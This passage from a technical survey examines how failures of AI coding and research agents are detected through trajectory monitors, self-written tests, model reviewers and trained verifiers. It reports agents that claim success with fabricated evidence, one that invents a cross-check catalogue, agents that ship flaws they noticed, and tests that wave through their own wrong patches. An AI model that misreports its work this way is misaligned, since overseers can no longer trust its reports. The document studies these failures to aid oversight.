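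In one Gemini run, the agent's own checking failed to correct a false premise. The task was to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent first tried with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error that `sudo` was not found. It then ran a line that created the folder without `sudo` and, if that succeeded, used `sudo` to create a user group. The same error came back, and the agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder.

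The folder must already have existed when the system complained about `sudo`, because the second half of the line runs only if the first half succeeds. The agent instead built a shared folder in the wrong place, inside its home directory, where it set the correct access rules and checked them.

Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error, in a median of five steps, so the presence of an error doesn't distinguish a failed run from a successful one. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When signals appeared, the agent responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This comparison is partly circular, because runs in which the agent notices and corrects its mistake tend to succeed.

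After lock-in, most agents carried on working. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did next.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
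| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabrication was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs but appeared at some point in 26% of them. In 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a response to failure rather than a cause. An agent that reports success because its check passed on the wrong folder presumably doesn't count as fabricating, so false reports of success would be more common than 26%. The agent's closing message is therefore a poor failure detector, and it is least reliable in failed runs.

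These figures come from runs collected from May 2025 onwards, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 that passed 19% to 45% of the tasks. Newer models may fail in different proportions. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or crashed, which may have removed some kinds of failure altogether.

### Watching without knowing the outcome

The annotators knew that each run had failed. To test whether a reader could tell without that knowledge, Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, a procedure that watches a run and can raise an alarm. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, producing 2,659 partial records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each record and judged whether the run had already locked in.

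The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 18.2% of the partial records that had passed lock-in when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Its miss rate $m$, the measure used for tests and reviewers, was therefore 82% and 71% respectively. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped much more with some causes than with others.

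| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task's name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

A blocked network connection or a missing program shows up in the agent's behaviour, but a neglected requirement leaves a record that looks like competent work on a slightly different task. The monitor can recognise this failure only if it knows what the agent was supposed to do. This is the oracle problem again, and it limits a reader of trajectories much as it limits a test suite. But having the requirements was clearly not enough, since the monitor still missed 78% of the failures that came from neglecting one. A stronger model might do better, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how well a person would do on the same partial records.

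The 82% would also be lower for a more reliable agent. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms 2–3% of the time. If 10 of an agent's 100 runs fail, a monitor with a recall of 28.8% that reads each run once flags about 3 of the failed runs. It also flags about 2 of the 90 successful ones, so only around 60% of its alarms are right. Reading each run repeatedly would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

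An alarm that goes off when a run gets too long would take much less compute, but a long run may mean only that the task is hard, since hard tasks take longer whatever the outcome. SWE-agent's failed runs do tend to be longer than its successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 of their agents, whose failed runs were 14% to 112% longer. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the pattern reversed, with successful agents taking 44.0 steps on average and failed ones 39.6.

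Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching for agents that start editing before they have read much code. Across the 19 agents, those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78). However, each agent edited early about as much on simple tasks as on complex ones. The signal mostly distinguishes weak agents from strong ones, so it is less useful to an operator who has already chosen an agent and needs to know which of its runs will fail.

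### Finding the faulty step automatically

When a run is already known to have failed, a model's task is easier because it only has to identify the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. It could save much of the labour that went into Liu and colleagues' taxonomy.

The usual benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its baseline methods show a model the whole record at once, show it one step at a time, or have it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining record contains the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models did badly at finding the decisive step.

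More recent models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the benchmark's two parts, whose runs average 9 and 29 steps.

| Model | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs | Correct agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
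| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

A random guess would find the step about 11% of the time in a 9-step run and 3% in a 29-step run, so the models clearly do better than chance, but they are still wrong about most of the long runs. All the percentages for long runs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues used 28 long runs. Opus 4.8 would then lead Opus 5 by a single run, and the 95% confidence interval for its score of 39.3% would be about 22% to 59%.

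Zheng and colleagues argue that models hold more information about the faulty step than they express. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the labelled step. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14.3%. On long runs the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. Unlike the prompted model, the probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of the difference may reflect general patterns, such as where in a run the annotators tend to place the error. Zheng and colleagues ran the probes only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in the larger models in the table.

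Other methods try to make the reasoning easier. *DeFA* (2026) and *FALAT* (2026) trace how each step depended on earlier ones, since the visible symptom may come long after the error. AgentRx has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the violations to a model that makes the final judgement. This resembles giving Zhao and colleagues' monitor the requirements, except that a model has to work out what a correct run would look like.

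*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the labels as costly and often ambiguous, and researchers define the decisive step in slightly different ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. *FALAT* defines it as an error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose an agent makes two independent mistakes, either of which is enough to fail the task. The first definition picks the earlier mistake. Neither mistake meets the second definition, because correcting one still leaves the other.

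Every run in Who&When is a known failure. A method built for this benchmark always identifies a step as the cause of failure, and it would do so even for a run that succeeded. It can help explain a failure that a test or a person has already found, but it can't show that a run failed.

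## Tests the agent writes for itself

A new issue comes without fail-to-pass tests, so many agents write their own. They must infer the correct behavior from the issue's text, so their reading of it becomes the test oracle.

### Fail first, then pass

The agent usually writes a test that triggers the bug, checks that it fails on the unchanged code, and submits its patch once the test passes, much as SWE-agent does in its successful runs. The initial failure matters because a test that passes on the buggy code can't show whether the patch fixed the bug. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent follows much the same procedure and sometimes tries a few extra cases before submitting.

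Some agents repeat the cycle many times. The agent in *XAgent* (2026) writes two bug-reproduction scripts and three other tests, then revises its patch until all five and the project's existing tests pass, or until it reaches a limit. But an agent that revises its patch in response to a test also fits the patch to that test, as GenProg did, so an eventual pass is weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on the first attempt.

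*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an experiment in which many faulty patches passed a set of generated tests. Among the first-draft patches that passed, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

### Choosing among many patches

An agent can also write many solutions and many tests, then choose the solution that the other solutions and the tests best support. Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft developed this method for short programming problems in *CodeT* (2022). On the HumanEval benchmark, the model wrote 100 solutions and up to 500 tests for each problem. To get a test, CodeT showed the model a function with a description but an empty body, followed by the start of a check. The model then completed the check with an input and an expected output.

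CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. If a group contains $|S_x|$ solutions and they pass $|S_y|$ tests, its score is

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

CodeT then submits any solution from the group with the highest score. In one problem, the program must check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct solutions passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. Another 30 solutions wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. They passed more tests, 226, but scored 6,780 because there were fewer of them.

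With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, picking a solution at random solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems, and picking by CodeT's rule solved 65.8%. On competition problems, the success rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement rule to throw out bad tests as well.

The rule rests on the assumptions that the solutions and tests are independent samples from the model, and that wrong solutions tend to be wrong in different ways, so they rarely agree by chance.

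### SWT-Bench and the fail-to-pass criterion

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts SWE-bench to evaluate the tests a model writes. The agent receives the issue and the buggy code, as in SWE-bench, but submits tests instead of a patch. It succeeds if at least one of its tests is a fail-to-pass test in SWE-bench's sense and none fails with the reference patch.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 met this criterion on 15.9% of 276 issues, and on 18.5% when it was instructed to run its tests before submitting them. Mündler and colleagues also used the agent's tests to filter its patches, keeping a patch only if every test either went from failing to passing or passed both before and after the patch. Of the patches they kept, 47.8% were sound, more than twice the share before filtering. However, the filter kept only 20% of the sound patches.

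An agent working on a new issue can't apply the full criterion because it has no reference patch. It can check that its test fails on the original code, but then it runs the test on its own patch. If the test and the patch are based on the same mistake, the test will pass even though the patch is wrong.

### One misreading, two wrong answers

A HumanEval problem shows how a test can repeat the mistake in the code it checks. The task is to sort a list in ascending order if the "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd and in descending order if it is even. This means adding the first and last numbers, but some of the model's solutions added every number from the first to the last. For the list 5, 3, 2, the intended sum is 7, so the correct answer is 2, 3, 5. The misreading gives a sum of 10 and the answer 5, 3, 2. A test written from the same misreading would expect 5, 3, 2, so the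 wrong code would pass and correct code would fail.

In this case, four solutions with the misreading passed the same 138 tests and scored 552, while three correct solutions passed 158 tests and scored 474, so CodeT chose a wrong one. On 53 of the 164 problems, the same model, code-cushman-001, produced a correct solution but CodeT didn't rank it first. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

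*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has an example from a real project. The mathematics library SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula. That changes the meaning, since $a$ divided by $1/b$ is $ab$, but a/1/b without brackets means $a$ divided by $b$. The reference patch repairs the check that decides when to print brackets. A plausible but incorrect patch simplifies the expression so that this case no longer comes up, and leaves the check as it was. Three tests for the bug treat the two patches differently:

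- A rigorous test requires the exact correct output for two expressions. It accepts the reference patch and rejects the incorrect one.
- A lax test requires only that the output differ from the known wrong output. It accepts both patches.
- A misaligned test requires the simplified form of the expression. It accepts the incorrect patch and rejects the reference patch.

All three tests fail on the original code. An agent that wrote the incorrect patch and either the lax or the misaligned test would therefore see the test fail before the patch and pass after it, as the procedure requires.

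To measure how often this happens, the researchers had the OpenHands agent, running GPT-5-mini, write a patch and a test in the same run. The percentages they report imply roughly these counts:

| | Patch is sound | Patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test meets the fail-to-pass criterion | 233 | 80 |
| Test does not meet it | 34 | 86 |

The test and the patch were both wrong on 86 of these 433 issues, 1.87 times the roughly 46 expected if their errors were independent. In the 80 cases at the top right, the test was valid by SWT-Bench's standard but so lax that the agent's wrong patch passed it, and the agent stopped there.

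The researchers take the correlation as a sign that the agent misread the issue once and carried the misreading into both the patch and the test. The correlation could also arise because harder issues make both more likely to be wrong. In SWT-Bench, SWE-agent with GPT-4 wrote its patches and tests in separate runs. It fixed 50 issues, reproduced 44, and did both for seven. Chance alone would give about eight, so the issues that were hard to fix don't seem to have been the ones that were hard to reproduce. But with so few issues fixed or reproduced, this is weak evidence against the difficulty explanation.

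Experiments that change what the model sees before it writes a test are more convincing. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug, and fewer that exposed it, than models shown the corrected version.

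The expected outputs seem to be a bigger problem than the choice of inputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared models' solutions on the real tests and on tests the models had written. The solutions scored up to 5% higher on the models' tests when a correct program supplied the expected outputs, and up to 40% higher when the model supplied both inputs and outputs. The solutions still failed some of the models' own tests, so a model can catch some of its errors this way.

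One remedy is to write the test before the patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes CoHarden, a method that forbids the agent to edit the project's code until it has a test. After the agent writes a patch, CoHarden creates faulty variants of it and has the agent strengthen the test to catch them. With CoHarden, the agent resolved 69.4% of issues, about 8 percentage points more than when it wrote the test and patch together. Writing the test first keeps a faulty patch from influencing the test, but it can't help if the agent misread the issue before writing either.

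### Testing the tests on 82,579 patches

A fail-to-pass result involves only one correct patch, the reference patch. Estimating a test suite's miss rate and false-alarm rate requires running it on many correct and incorrect patches. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and a newer benchmark called DeepSWE.

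Lu and colleagues collected patches from the runs of many coding agents and sorted them into correct and incorrect pools by whether they passed the benchmarks' official tests. After removing near-duplicates and capping the size of each pool, they had 82,579 patches, or about 45 correct and 89 incorrect per task. A coding agent then wrote a test suite for each task, and the researchers ran that suite on the buggy code, on the code with the reference patch, and on the code with each patch from the two pools.

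For task $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if the suite fails on the buggy code and passes with the reference patch, and 0 otherwise. Let $w_i$ be the share of incorrect patches that the suite rejects, and $c_i$ the share of correct patches that it accepts. The benchmark reports eight figures, of which four matter most here:

- Reference recognition is the average of $g_i$ over all 619 tasks.
- Wrong-patch detection is the average of $w_i$.
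- Correct-patch acceptance is the average of $c_i$.
- Joint validation is the share of tasks on which $g_i$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ all equal 1, so that the suite recognises the reference patch and gives the right verdict on every patch in both pools.

| Model | Reference recognition | Wrong-patch detection | Correct-patch acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
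| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 5.17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.03% | 82.53% | 49.36% | 4.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint validation score, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.95% to 11.47%, but its lead over the two Claude models in the table was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced than any of these, with 74.12% detection, 76.47% acceptance and 5.49% joint validation.

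Detection is easy to achieve on its own, since a suite that fails every patch rejects all the incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites show some tendency to reject correct patches too. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 96.82% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34.26% of the correct ones.

Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected every incorrect patch on 47.66% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.59%. If these successes were independent, both would occur on 13.6% of tasks. The joint validation score is lower, at 9.21%, which is what one would expect if demanding suites tend to reject too much and lenient ones tend to accept too much. (Joint validation also requires reference recognition, which may explain part of the difference.)

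### The Caddy example

One task comes from the web server Caddy, whose `default_bind` setting specifies the network addresses it should use. If a user lists several addresses, Caddy fails to read the second one and doesn't start. The requested fix would let users list several addresses and override the setting for individual sites.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test suite that fails on the buggy code and passes with the reference patch, so it counts as recognising the reference. But the suite doesn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepts an incorrect patch. It also requires an error message when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejects a correct patch. Across all the patches for this task, the suite rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

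The issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses or what should happen when the setting is empty, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to guess. It made up a requirement for the empty setting. If the order doesn't matter to Caddy's users, though, the "incorrect" patch could be sound and the official tests wrong to reject it.

### How far to trust the scores

The audits described earlier showed that official tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code. Lu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having a language model rate each task's official tests from 0 to 100. They dropped tasks that scored below 80 and reviewed the results by hand, but the Caddy task still got through.

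A faulty patch that passes the official tests is labelled correct, so a suite that rightly rejects it scores lower on acceptance. SWE-ABS estimated that 15–20% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If the share were similar here, a flawless suite would score only 80–85% on acceptance. That is still far above 50%, so bad labels probably explain only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score.

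Joint validation is also a strict measure, and it gets stricter as the pools grow. A suite with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, would judge all 133 patches for an average task correctly only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for ten patches. A score of 9.21% therefore doesn't mean that the other 91% of suites are useless, and scores from pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

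Lu and colleagues also removed tasks if the agents they tried could consistently reproduce the bug. The remaining tasks are harder to test than ordinary issues, so an agent's tests should do somewhat better in everyday use.

### What survives the filter

When self-written tests are used to filter patches, detection and acceptance matter more than joint validation. If an operator accepts only patches that pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, and the benchmark's average rates hold across the operator's various issues, 50.20% of sound patches and at most 11.43% of faulty ones will pass. These rates are the values of $1-f$ and $m$ in the formula from the first section.

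If half of 1,000 patches are sound, the tests accept 251 of the 500 sound patches and 57 of the 500 faulty ones, so about 81% of the accepted patches are sound. If only a tenth are sound, the tests accept 50 of the 100 sound patches and 103 of the 900 faulty ones, so about 33% of the accepted patches are sound. In both cases, the operator throws away about half of the sound patches.

| Who writes the tests | Sound patches kept | Sound share of accepted patches, if half are sound | Sound share of accepted patches, if a tenth are sound |
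|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 75% | 25% |

By this calculation, Claude Opus 5 is a better filter than GPT-5.6 Sol on every count, even though its joint validation score is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 discards less good work than Claude Opus 5 but lets more faulty patches through. The choice between the two Claude models depends on whether making another attempt is worse than missing a bug.

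The sound shares are slightly too low, because runs that crash or time out get no credit on the benchmark. Some of the 11.43% are faulty patches for which the tests produced no result, and an operator who requires a pass would reject them. However, "sound" means only that a patch passes the official tests.

Errors also cluster by issue, which the averages don't show. If a suite tests for an invented requirement, as in the Caddy example, it may reject all ten of an operator's sound patches for that issue, rather than the five that the average would suggest.

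### Does writing tests lead to better patches?

A test that is unreliable for judging the final patch might still help an agent while it works, for instance by showing how the code behaves. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this benefit in 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

Models differed widely in how often they wrote test files, and how often they did so had little relation to how many issues they solved. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about whether writing tests affects the solve rate, because the models differ in many other ways.

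Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions and ran four of the models again on the same 500 issues.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
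| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

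The study counted only Python files whose names mark them as tests. An agent could still run the project's own tests or check its work by typing a command into the terminal, so the study doesn't compare testing with no testing. The files it did count were often not tests in the strict sense. On issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 lines per issue that print a value and only 5 that check one automatically. Printing a value can't produce a test failure, so the model has to look at the value and decide whether it is right, which again depends on how it has read the issue.

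The quality of the tests may explain why the overall effect is so small. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent received a test that another tool had written. Rigorous tests raised the share of issues it solved by 8.5 percentage points, lax ones made no difference, and misaligned ones lowered that share by 3.6 points. The average gain over all 1,578 cases was about 2 points. An agent with no reference patch can't reliably tell which kind of test it has.

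Training a model to write better tests may help more than telling it to write them. Lu and colleagues took a version of the small model Qwen3-30B already trained on 1.9 billion tokens (word fragments) of repair runs, then trained it on 4 billion more from runs in which an agent wrote tests. They chose runs whose tests were good at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. Joint validation tripled from 1.29% to 3.88%. The model also became better at repairing code. Its average success rate rose from 67.53% to 71.84% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.08% to 63.30% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 46.56% to 50.70% on SWE-bench Pro.

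However, the improved model was trained on about three times as much data as the original. Without a comparison model trained on 4 billion more tokens of repair runs, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from learning to write tests and how much from extra training of any kind.

Lu and colleagues tested the selection method separately, using 2 billion tokens of test-writing runs for each method. Choosing runs by how well their tests judged many patches gave a joint validation score of 3.23%, versus 2.26% for choosing by reference recognition alone. Repair success differed by less than one percentage point on all three benchmarks.

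## Model reviewers in place of human ones

When there are no hidden tests and no programmer has time to read a patch, an operator can ask a language model to review it. Companies already do this on a large scale. At the one described earlier, pull requests per developer doubled and AI models took over much of the reviewing. A model reviewer is cheap and always available, but it may miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the patch.

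Model reviewers differ in what they read and in where their judgement comes from.

| Reviewer | What it reads | What it returns | Where its judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent criticising itself | The task and its own patch, usually with its trajectory still in view | Objections, a revised patch, or both | The same training that produced the patch |
| Separate model reviewer | The diff (the lines a change adds and removes) or the whole trajectory | Written comments, sometimes a verdict | General training, and in some cases people's ratings of its reviews |
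| Trained verifier | The task, the trajectory and the patch | A score between 0 and 1 | Test results on earlier runs |

### Asking an agent to check its own work

Self-critique needs no separate reviewer, because the operator asks the agent to look for mistakes in its own finished work and revise it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that this didn't improve models' answers to reasoning problems when they had no outside feedback. A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong may change correct ones too.

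Self-critique did better in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), in which four models reviewed pull requests that each contained a known defect. Asking a model to go over its own review and improve it raised the share of defects it found by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points. The gain for GPT-5.2, which had found the most defects in a single attempt, was small and not statistically significant.

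The two results are compatible. A reasoning problem has one final answer, so a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A review is a list of comments, and the benchmark gives credit if any of them identifies the known defect, so adding comments can only help. The instructions pushed the models in that direction, telling them that they had probably missed bugs and should keep any objection they were unsure about. (The self-critique runs also started from a more detailed prompt, which may explain some of the gain.)

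An agent that reviews its own work also has to act on the flaws it finds. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects from first idea to written report. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and then delivered the work without fixing it.

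In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 compared a chemical model with a control that gave exactly zero. Its self-review pointed out that the control had to give zero because of how the agent had set up the sampling, which made the comparison partly circular. The conclusion still presented the contrast as robust. Fei and colleagues suggest that the program around the model could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

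### Code-review agents on known defects

A separate reviewer model at least starts without the reasoning of the model that wrote the code. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early example, was trained on people's ratings of its critiques of code. It helped people find bugs, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

Pereira and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to measure how many defects current reviewers find. For each issue, they traced the faulty lines to the pull request that introduced them and gave the reviewer that pull request. They kept 174 of the 500 tasks, excluding those with no single originating pull request and those where Claude Opus 4.5 judged that a more careful review could not have prevented the problem.

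The best systems found about a third of the known defects, so their miss rate $m$ was about 67%. With self-critique, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of all the defects, although model judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. That rating was generous, since the judges were told to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can make many reasonable comments and miss most of the defects.

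Suppose an operator accepts every patch in which the reviewer finds no defect. With $m$ at 0.67, acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is sound by at most $1/0.67$, or 1.5, even if the reviewer never objects to sound code. If half the patches are sound before review, at most 60% of the accepted ones are sound.

This may underrate the models. The projects' maintainers had merged all of these pull requests, so the benchmark contains only defects they had missed. A model that finds a third of those would be a useful addition to human review. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google doesn't disclose, the reviewers had only the diff and the pull request's title and description, and they couldn't run code. However, the defects are public, and some of the models may have been trained on the fixes, which would inflate their scores.

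Other benchmarks give similar results. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex on issues that human reviewers had raised, and the systems identified only about 40% of them. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) used reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions. Two existing review systems consistently found few of the defects (low recall), and models such as Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 objected too rarely.

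*CR-Bench-v2* can't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms on sound pull requests, because every pull request in it contains a defect. A team that blocked a merge after any comment would stop more faulty pull requests, but the benchmark can't show how many sound ones it would also stop. An earlier version, *CR-Bench* (2026), describes a trade-off in which agents either stay precise and risk missing critical problems, or find more problems but overwhelm engineers with unhelpful comments.

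*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind the data-transfer tool curl permanently closed its security bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. People were submitting whatever a model produced, so the low share reflects how they used the models as well as how often the models were wrong.

### Verifiers trained on test results

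A trained verifier gives a number instead of comments. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early one, and *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger one.

1. Agents attempt many programming tasks that come with fail-to-pass tests.
2. The tests label each run as resolved or unresolved.
3. A language model reads each complete run and learns to answer YES if it was resolved and NO if it wasn't.
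4. For a new run, the verifier's score is the probability it gives to YES, divided by the total probability it gives to YES and NO.

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The operator has an agent attempt a task many times and submits the attempt with the highest score. With 32 attempts per task, this raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

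Choosing the best attempt is easier than detecting a failure, because the verifier only has to rank attempts at the same task. For example, it might score the correct patch 0.4 and the faulty one 0.3 on one task, and score them 0.9 and 0.8 on another. It ranks the correct patch first both times, but an acceptance threshold of 0.5 would reject the correct patch on the first task and accept the faulty one on the second. If all 32 attempts are wrong, one of them still has the highest score, so ranking alone doesn't detect the failure.

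Two early verifiers built by Shum and colleagues raised an agent's score by nearly the same amount when choosing among attempts (4.7 and 4.5 points). But one was much better at separating resolved from unresolved runs, and its scores were about three times closer to the true chance of success. When the researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning, this verifier produced steady improvement, while the other made training collapse.

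A common measure of that general ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen resolved run scores higher than a randomly chosen unresolved one. With the best mix of training data, the AUC was 0.805 for runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.755 for runs by the stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max. It was also lower for Qwen3-Coder-Max with every other mix. This fits the earlier suggestion that better agents' failures are harder to detect, though a comparison of two agents is only weak evidence.

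A verifier trained on test results also inherits the tests' errors. If the tests accept a patch that breaks an unusual case, the verifier learns to answer YES to patches like it. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but these mistakes don't, because they systematically fall on the cases the contributor didn't think to test. SWE-ABS conservatively estimates that SWE-bench's tests accept about 30% of faulty patches. A verifier that reproduced those results perfectly would have the same miss rate. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because it scores the chosen patches with tests of the same kind.

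Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that trained verifiers often rely on style, and that the agent's stated thoughts can affect their scores more than the patch does. An agent that confidently explains a wrong fix may therefore get a higher score than it deserves.

### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a model reviewer, an operator would want to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the work. Fei and colleagues did this for the model that judged their 800 research runs. Three experts checked 50 of the runs for 45 failure patterns, and their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds.

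The judge was itself an agent, running Claude Opus 5. It received the code, logs, data files and report from each run, and it could rerun calculations. For comparison, Fei and colleagues gave the transcript alone to the same model in a single call. Their published accuracy, precision and recall imply roughly these error rates for deciding whether a run shows a given pattern:

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa with the experts |
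|---|---|---|---|
| One call, transcript only | 37% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Agent with all the files | 19% | 4% | 0.75 |

Model reviewers need access to the files because some failures can't be detected from the final report alone. In a study of two historical texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported that it had catalogued 30 items from one and 14 from the other as a cross-check, but its code and files contained no such catalogue. A model grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the work full marks on every scale.

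Agreement was weaker for failures that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, such as searching too narrowly, holding on to a failing approach, or reviewing its own work superficially. These are much harder to settle than whether a report contradicts a data file. Fei and colleagues treat their figures for this group as less certain, though they don't publish the agreement for each type. The less certain figures include the 82.5% of runs in which agents shipped a flaw they had noticed.

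The validation has other weaknesses. The experts refined the pattern definitions on the same 50 runs later used to test the judge, so agreement might be lower on fresh runs. The published figures also imply that the judge marked about 10 patterns per run in those 50, against an average of 16 over all 800. Either the sample was unusual or the judge marked patterns more readily in the other runs, where its false-alarm rate would then be higher than 4%.

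When an agent rarely fails, a random sample of its work would be a poor test of the judge. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items contain a defect. A random sample of 100 would include about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The operator therefore has to collect extra examples of failures, which someone must first find.

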